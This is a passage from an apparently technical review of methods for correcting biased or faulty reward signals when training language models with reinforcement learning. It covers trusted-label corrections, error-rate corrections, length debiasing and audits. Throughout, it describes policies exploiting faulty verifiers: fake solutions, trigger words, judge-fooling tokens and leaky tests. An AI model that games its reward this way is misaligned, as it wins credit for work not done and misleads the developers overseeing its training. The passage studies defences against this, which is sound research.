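The dispute affects much of the other evidence on verifier errors. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. If a Qwen model's score can rise by 21 points when the rewards contain no information about correctness, a rise after training with a faulty verifier is weak evidence that the verifier is good enough. A control run with random rewards is a better baseline than the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards raise the score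 by 7.7 points more than random ones do, which is about a quarter of their gain over the untrained model.

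## Estimating the bias and removing it

A developer who has an estimate $\hat b$ of the reward bias $b$ can subtract it from the training reward. The policy then trains on $r+(b-\hat b)$, so the remaining shift in the policy gradient is the gradient of the expected discounted sum of $b-\hat b$.

When a language model writes one answer per prompt, the remaining shift is the covariance of $b-\hat b$ with the score. The estimate must therefore match how the error differs between the answers the policy gives, but its average level doesn't matter. The reward model that overrates long answers by 0.2 makes an average error of 0.1. Subtracting that average from every answer's reward removes none of the shift, but subtracting 0.5 from long answers and 0.3 from short ones removes all of it, even though both numbers are 0.3 too high.

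With several steps, the average error at a state matters too. In the two-step problem with $w=0.6$ and $p=q=0.5$, the average error at $s_2$ is 0.3. If the developer subtracts 0.3 from the reward for both actions there, attempting a problem no longer brings extra reward on average, and the shift in $\theta_1$ disappears. The shift of $-0.0375$ in $\theta_2$ remains because a fake still gets 0.6 too much reward relative to a proper solution.

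### Combining cheap and trusted labels

A developer can also estimate $\nabla B$ directly, without a model of the error. Suppose the faulty checker marks $K$ episodes. A trusted but expensive source, such as a careful human, marks $m$ further episodes from the same policy, and the checker marks those as well. The combined estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)\,\tilde G^i_t+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^j_t\mid s^j_t)\,\big(G^j_t-\tilde G^j_t\big).$$

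The first part averages to $\nabla J+\nabla B$. In the second part, $G_t-\tilde G_t$ is the negative of the discounted sum of the errors still to come, so this part averages to $-\nabla B$. The total averages to $\nabla J$ for any $K$ and $m$, however bad the checker is. Any bias in the trusted marks remains.

The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}]}{K}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}[D^{(1)}]}{m},$$

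where $D^{(1)}$ is the correction from one trusted episode. In the two-step example, $D^{(1)}$ is $(-0.15,\,0.15)$ if the episode contains a fake solution, which has a probability of 0.25, and zero otherwise. Its mean squared length is 0.01125. Subtracting $\|\nabla B\|^2=0.0028$ leaves a variance of 0.0084.

The correction therefore replaces a squared bias of 0.0028 with an added variance of $0.0084/m$. These are equal at $m=3$, so with more than three trusted episodes the corrected update is closer to the true gradient on average. Over a whole run, even one trusted episode per update is enough for the correction to help, because bias accumulates faster than random error. After 100 updates with roughly constant gradients, the squared bias would be 28 and the added variance 0.84.

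The cheap labels still help. An estimate from the $m$ trusted episodes alone has a variance of $0.0234/m$, almost three times that of the estimate that also uses the cheap labels. If a trusted label costs 130 times as much as a cheap one, the best mixture is about 22 cheap episodes for each trusted one, which gives half the variance of spending the same budget on trusted labels only.

A rough model of the error reduces the variance further. If the developer first subtracts 0.5 from the reward for anything that looks like a fake, the trusted episodes are needed only to correct the remaining 0.1. The added variance then falls by a factor of 36, and the estimate is still unbiased.

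### How much of the bias to correct

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference, and several recent methods apply it to training. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) combines a few episodes from an accurate environment with many from a less accurate one that takes less compute, so it can also correct a simulator's errors. *PPI-SVRG* (2026) adds a second variance-reduction technique, which uses the gradient at a saved earlier point as a reference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) corrects preference labels for methods such as DPO. It uses a human-labelled set to estimate how far an AI judge's preferences differ from human ones, then subtracts the difference.

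Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study how strongly to correct. Let $g_m$ be the gradient from the trusted marks. Let $\tilde g_m$ and $\tilde g_K$ be the gradients from the cheap marks on the trusted episodes and on the other $K$. For any fixed weight $c$, the estimate

$$g_m+c\,(\tilde g_K-\tilde g_m)$$

is unbiased, because the bracket averages to zero. Setting $c=1$ gives the estimator above and $c=0$ ignores the cheap labels. Even with unlimited cheap labels and the best $c$, the variance is at least $S/m$, where

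$$S=\sigma^2-\frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of one episode's gradient with trusted marks and with cheap marks, and $C$ is the covariance of the two gradients. $S$ is the part of the trusted gradient's variance that the cheap gradient cannot predict. In the two-step example, the best $c$ is 0.74 and $S=0.0062$.

Frankel and colleagues get below this limit by accepting some bias. Their estimator corrects only a fraction $a$ of the shift, and the mean squared error is lowest at

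$$a=\frac{\|\nabla B\|^2}{\|\nabla B\|^2+S/m}.$$

A large bias or a large trusted sample brings $a$ close to 1. The table applies these formulas to the two-step example with unlimited cheap labels. Leaving the bias in would give an error of 0.0028 in every row.

| Trusted episodes | Trusted marks only | Full correction, $c=1$ | Best unbiased | Best with some bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0234 | 0.0084 | 0.0062 | 0.0019 |
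| 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0028 | 0.0021 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 30 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The last column is the best choice for a single update but can be a poor one for a whole run. With three trusted episodes, $a$ is 0.58, so 42% of the shift remains in every update and accumulates. After 100 updates with roughly constant gradients, the total squared error would be about 25 times that of the best unbiased estimator. Frankel and colleagues also note the persistent bias and develop a variant that drives it to zero over time.

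In their version for GRPO, the trusted source and the cheap one score the same answers to some prompts, and they normalise each set of scores separately. Combining the scores before normalising would not work, because dividing by the standard deviation is not additive. The correction therefore recovers the update that GRPO would make with trusted scores, which still differs from $\nabla J$. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, they report better results than earlier methods of this type when human labels are scarce.

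### Corrections for known error rates

If a verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, its false-positive rate $\rho_+$ and false-negative rate $\rho_-$ describe its bias completely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections for this case.

The backward correction requires both rates. It replaces the verifier's mark $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, by

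$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

With $\rho_+=0.1$ and $\rho_-=0.2$, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one $-0.14$. A right answer then earns $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$ on average, and a wrong one earns 0. However, dividing by Youden's index $Y$ increases the variance. At $Y=0.3$, the corrected marks have 11 times the variance of the original marks.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_-$. It weights the scores of accepted answers by $\rho_-$ and those of rejected answers by $-(1-\rho_-)$, which makes the expected update point along $\nabla J$. The average weight is $(1-\rho_-)\rho_--\rho_-(1-\rho_-)=0$ for a right answer and $\rho_+\rho_--(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho_-)=-Y$ for a wrong one. On average, the correction therefore only pushes down wrong answers, with strength $Y$, and this gives an expected update of $Y\,\nabla J$. The formula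 doesn't divide by $Y$, which may be why Cai and colleagues found that this version trains faster and stays stable under heavier noise.

For single answers with the same error rates on every prompt, though, neither correction changes the direction of REINFORCE's expected update, which was already right. The forward weights equal $\tilde r-(1-\rho_-)$, the ordinary mark minus a constant baseline. The backward correction subtracts a constant and divides by $Y$, so it acts like a higher learning rate. With a KL penalty, it also acts like lowering the penalty coefficient from $\lambda$ to $\lambda Y$. The backward correction helps more when the error rates differ between prompts and the developer knows each one, because it restores the weight of prompts that the verifier marks inaccurately. It also helps more in multi-step problems, where it removes the extra reward for attempting a problem and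 guessing.

GRPO cancels the backward correction because dividing by the standard deviation undoes any change of scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore also replaces the divisor. It takes the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part caused by the verifier's random errors, which gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the true rewards.

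They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two reward models as verifiers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. By their theory, with about 750 answers of each kind, the relative error in $Y$ is at most about a quarter, with 95% confidence. The table shows the accuracy after training.

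| Model and algorithm | Verifier | No correction | Corrected marks only | Corrected marks and divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.61% | 74.88% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.90% | 73.20% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 63.98% | 68.50% | – |
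| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.52% | 59.21% | – |

The second accuracy column shows roughly how much results vary between runs. Under GRPO, correcting the marks alone should change nothing, yet one score fell by 3.65 points and the other rose by 0.76. The gains from the full correction, 2.65 and 2.81 points, are both smaller than that 3.65-point drop.

The gains with Dr. GRPO are more consistent, but they may come from the weaker effective KL penalty. An uncorrected run with the coefficient lowered to $\lambda Y$ and a higher learning rate would test this. In another experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues flipped accurate marks at known rates. The small Llama model reached 71.04% with the flipped marks and the correction, and 65.69% with accurate marks. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Restoring the accurate gradient cannot by itself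 explain why the corrected run did better than the run with accurate marks.

On programming problems, where the verifier accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward with real verifiers. With artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. The method needs only modest extra computation, because a small language model rechecks about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to keep a running estimate of $\rho_-$. A developer can also use such a model to correct the marks directly. TinyV runs one after every rejection, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. This removes false negatives but can add false positives.

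### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

Both corrections assume that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. This assumption fails when the answer key contains a mistake the model tends to make. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each problem 40% of the time, one common wrong answer 40% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 20%, and that the key lists the common wrong answer as correct on one problem in five.

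Averaged over all problems, the verifier has a false-negative rate of 20%, a false-positive rate of 13% and a $Y$ of 0.67. Given these true rates, the backward correction changes the reward for an accepted answer to 1.3 and for a rejected one to $-0.2$. On the problems with a wrong key, this increases the misleading difference in reward between the common mistake and the right answer from 1 to 1.5. The forward weights leave the difference at 1.

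Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with wrong keys taken from the model's own errors. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the keys helped. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the wrong keys lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the total and by 9.8 points when every key was wrong. Leaky unit tests violate the same assumption.

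An estimate based on the answer's content can remove some of this bias. *TRUER* (2026) uses one where the model's majority answer replaces the answer key. It trains a second language model, the rectifier, on questions with known answers, giving extra weight to popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones. The rectifier is given the question and a proposed solution, but not the known answer or whether the solution is in the majority. It outputs a score $p$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is $1-2(p-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, minus a small penalty if its explanation contradicts its score. Apart from that penalty, its average reward is highest when $p$ equals the probability that the solution is right. The method requires questions with trusted answers, and the rectifier's errors on new questions must be similar to its errors on those.

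### Length

The simplest way to remove a length bias from a finished reward model is to plot its scores against answer length, fit a line and subtract it. This takes almost no compute, but the slope also includes any real connection between length and quality.

The earlier reward model adds 0.05 per 100 tokens, which makes answers 50 tokens longer at $\lambda=0.1$. If the true reward also rises by 0.03 per 100 tokens because longer answers tend to be more complete, a line fitted to $\tilde r$ against length has a slope of 0.08 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that slope leaves a bias of $-0.03$ per 100 tokens, which makes answers 30 tokens shorter than an accurate reward would. To separate the two slopes, a developer needs trusted scores for some answers and can then fit the line to $\tilde r-r$ instead. This requires far fewer trusted scores than estimating every answer's error, but it removes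 only the part of $b$ that varies with length.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) removes the bias while training the reward model. A second model learns to predict the reward from the length of the answer. The reward model trains on two losses. One penalizes correlation between its scores and these predictions, and the other is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which trains it to agree with the annotators. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The Bradley–Terry loss can preserve a real preference for longer answers, but if the annotators overrate length, it preserves that error too.

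An appendix to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how much a length correction can matter when the reward is a frozen critic's score. With the raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy on new problems fell by 17 points. The gap between the average score and the share of problems actually solved grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Turning the score into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.6 kept it accurate on average, but its error still varied with length, so answers became 20% shorter and accuracy fell by 4 points. Length and accuracy both held only when a debiasing step was added to the threshold.

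### Penalties for uncertainty

Without trusted labels, a developer can lower the reward wherever several estimates of it disagree. In the two-step problem, suppose 60% of a large panel of judges accept a given fake and mark it 1, while the rest mark it 0. The marks have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average lowers the fake's reward to 0.11 and removes more than four fifths of the shift.

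The subtraction also creates errors. If 80% of the judges accept an unusual but proper solution, its reward falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If every judge accepts the fake, the penalty for disagreement is zero, so the subtraction doesn't reduce errors that all the judges share.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of the reward based on how much several networks disagree when predicting the return and how much annotators disagree with each other. The method assumes that the average size of the reward error is below some increasing function of these two disagreements. It reduced reward hacking in grid worlds by up to 93.6% compared with nine other algorithms, but it requires training several networks and collecting several ratings per action. The annotators were simulated, so the result does not show that real annotators disagree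 where the reward is wrong.

### New labels during training

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with an accurate one at regular intervals in their experiments with trigger words. According to Gupta and Joshi, using an accurate verifier at one step in ten turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using one at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

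The identity may explain why so many accurate steps were necessary. If a fraction $f$ of the updates uses accurate rewards, the average update is $\nabla J+(1-f)\nabla B$, so using accurate rewards in one step out of ten leaves 90% of the shift. Using them in every second step halves the shift, as would a trigger that worked only half the time, and the models had not exploited such a trigger. The trusted-label estimator uses accurate marks more efficiently, because correcting every update with accurate marks for a tenth of the episodes cancels the whole shift on average.

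Choosing which problems to label can also help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training collapsed when the model's majority answer determined the reward. Labeling 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose them at random.

Another option is to find answers that fool the judge and retrain it on them. In an experiment with ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that false positives had caused. But a new search still found tokens that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

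Some methods update the reward without any new trusted labels. Huang and colleagues' R2M builds new comparisons from the answers that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. If the highest-scoring answer is overrated, the update strengthens the error, so R2M's gains in win rate are not evidence that it removes such errors. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* refines answer keys as the policy improves and reports average gains of 3.6 to 3.9% on benchmarks similar to the training data. It notes that a wrong key influences training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it.

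### Why an early audit can miss the later shift

An audit before training measures errors on the starting policy's answers, but the shift depends on the answers the policy gives later. Suppose the verifier wrongly rewards every answer containing a certain phrase, and one answer in a thousand contains it. An audit of 300 answers has a 74% chance of missing the phrase. The shift towards the phrase is also tiny at that stage, so the audit's estimate is accurate for the first updates. If the phrase later appears in 10% of answers and the verifier makes no other mistakes, the shift towards it is 90 times as large.

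Reweighting the old answers by the ratio of their new probability to their old one works only for answers in the audit, and it becomes very noisy as the policy moves away from its starting point. Error rates from artificially altered answers, such as those El Mansouri and colleagues used, may also be misleading, because a verifier may reject an altered number but accept the mistakes a model makes by itself.

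Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy trained against a weak judge that checked answers against medical criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In a run with majority-vote rewards, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

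Early audits work better when errors are confined to particular tasks and the policy cannot learn to trigger them elsewhere. In Zhang's study of leaky programming tests, sampling 16 programs per task before training was enough to predict where wrong programs would earn reward, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false positives. If the policy can learn to trigger an error, the trusted labels have to come from its current answers throughout training.
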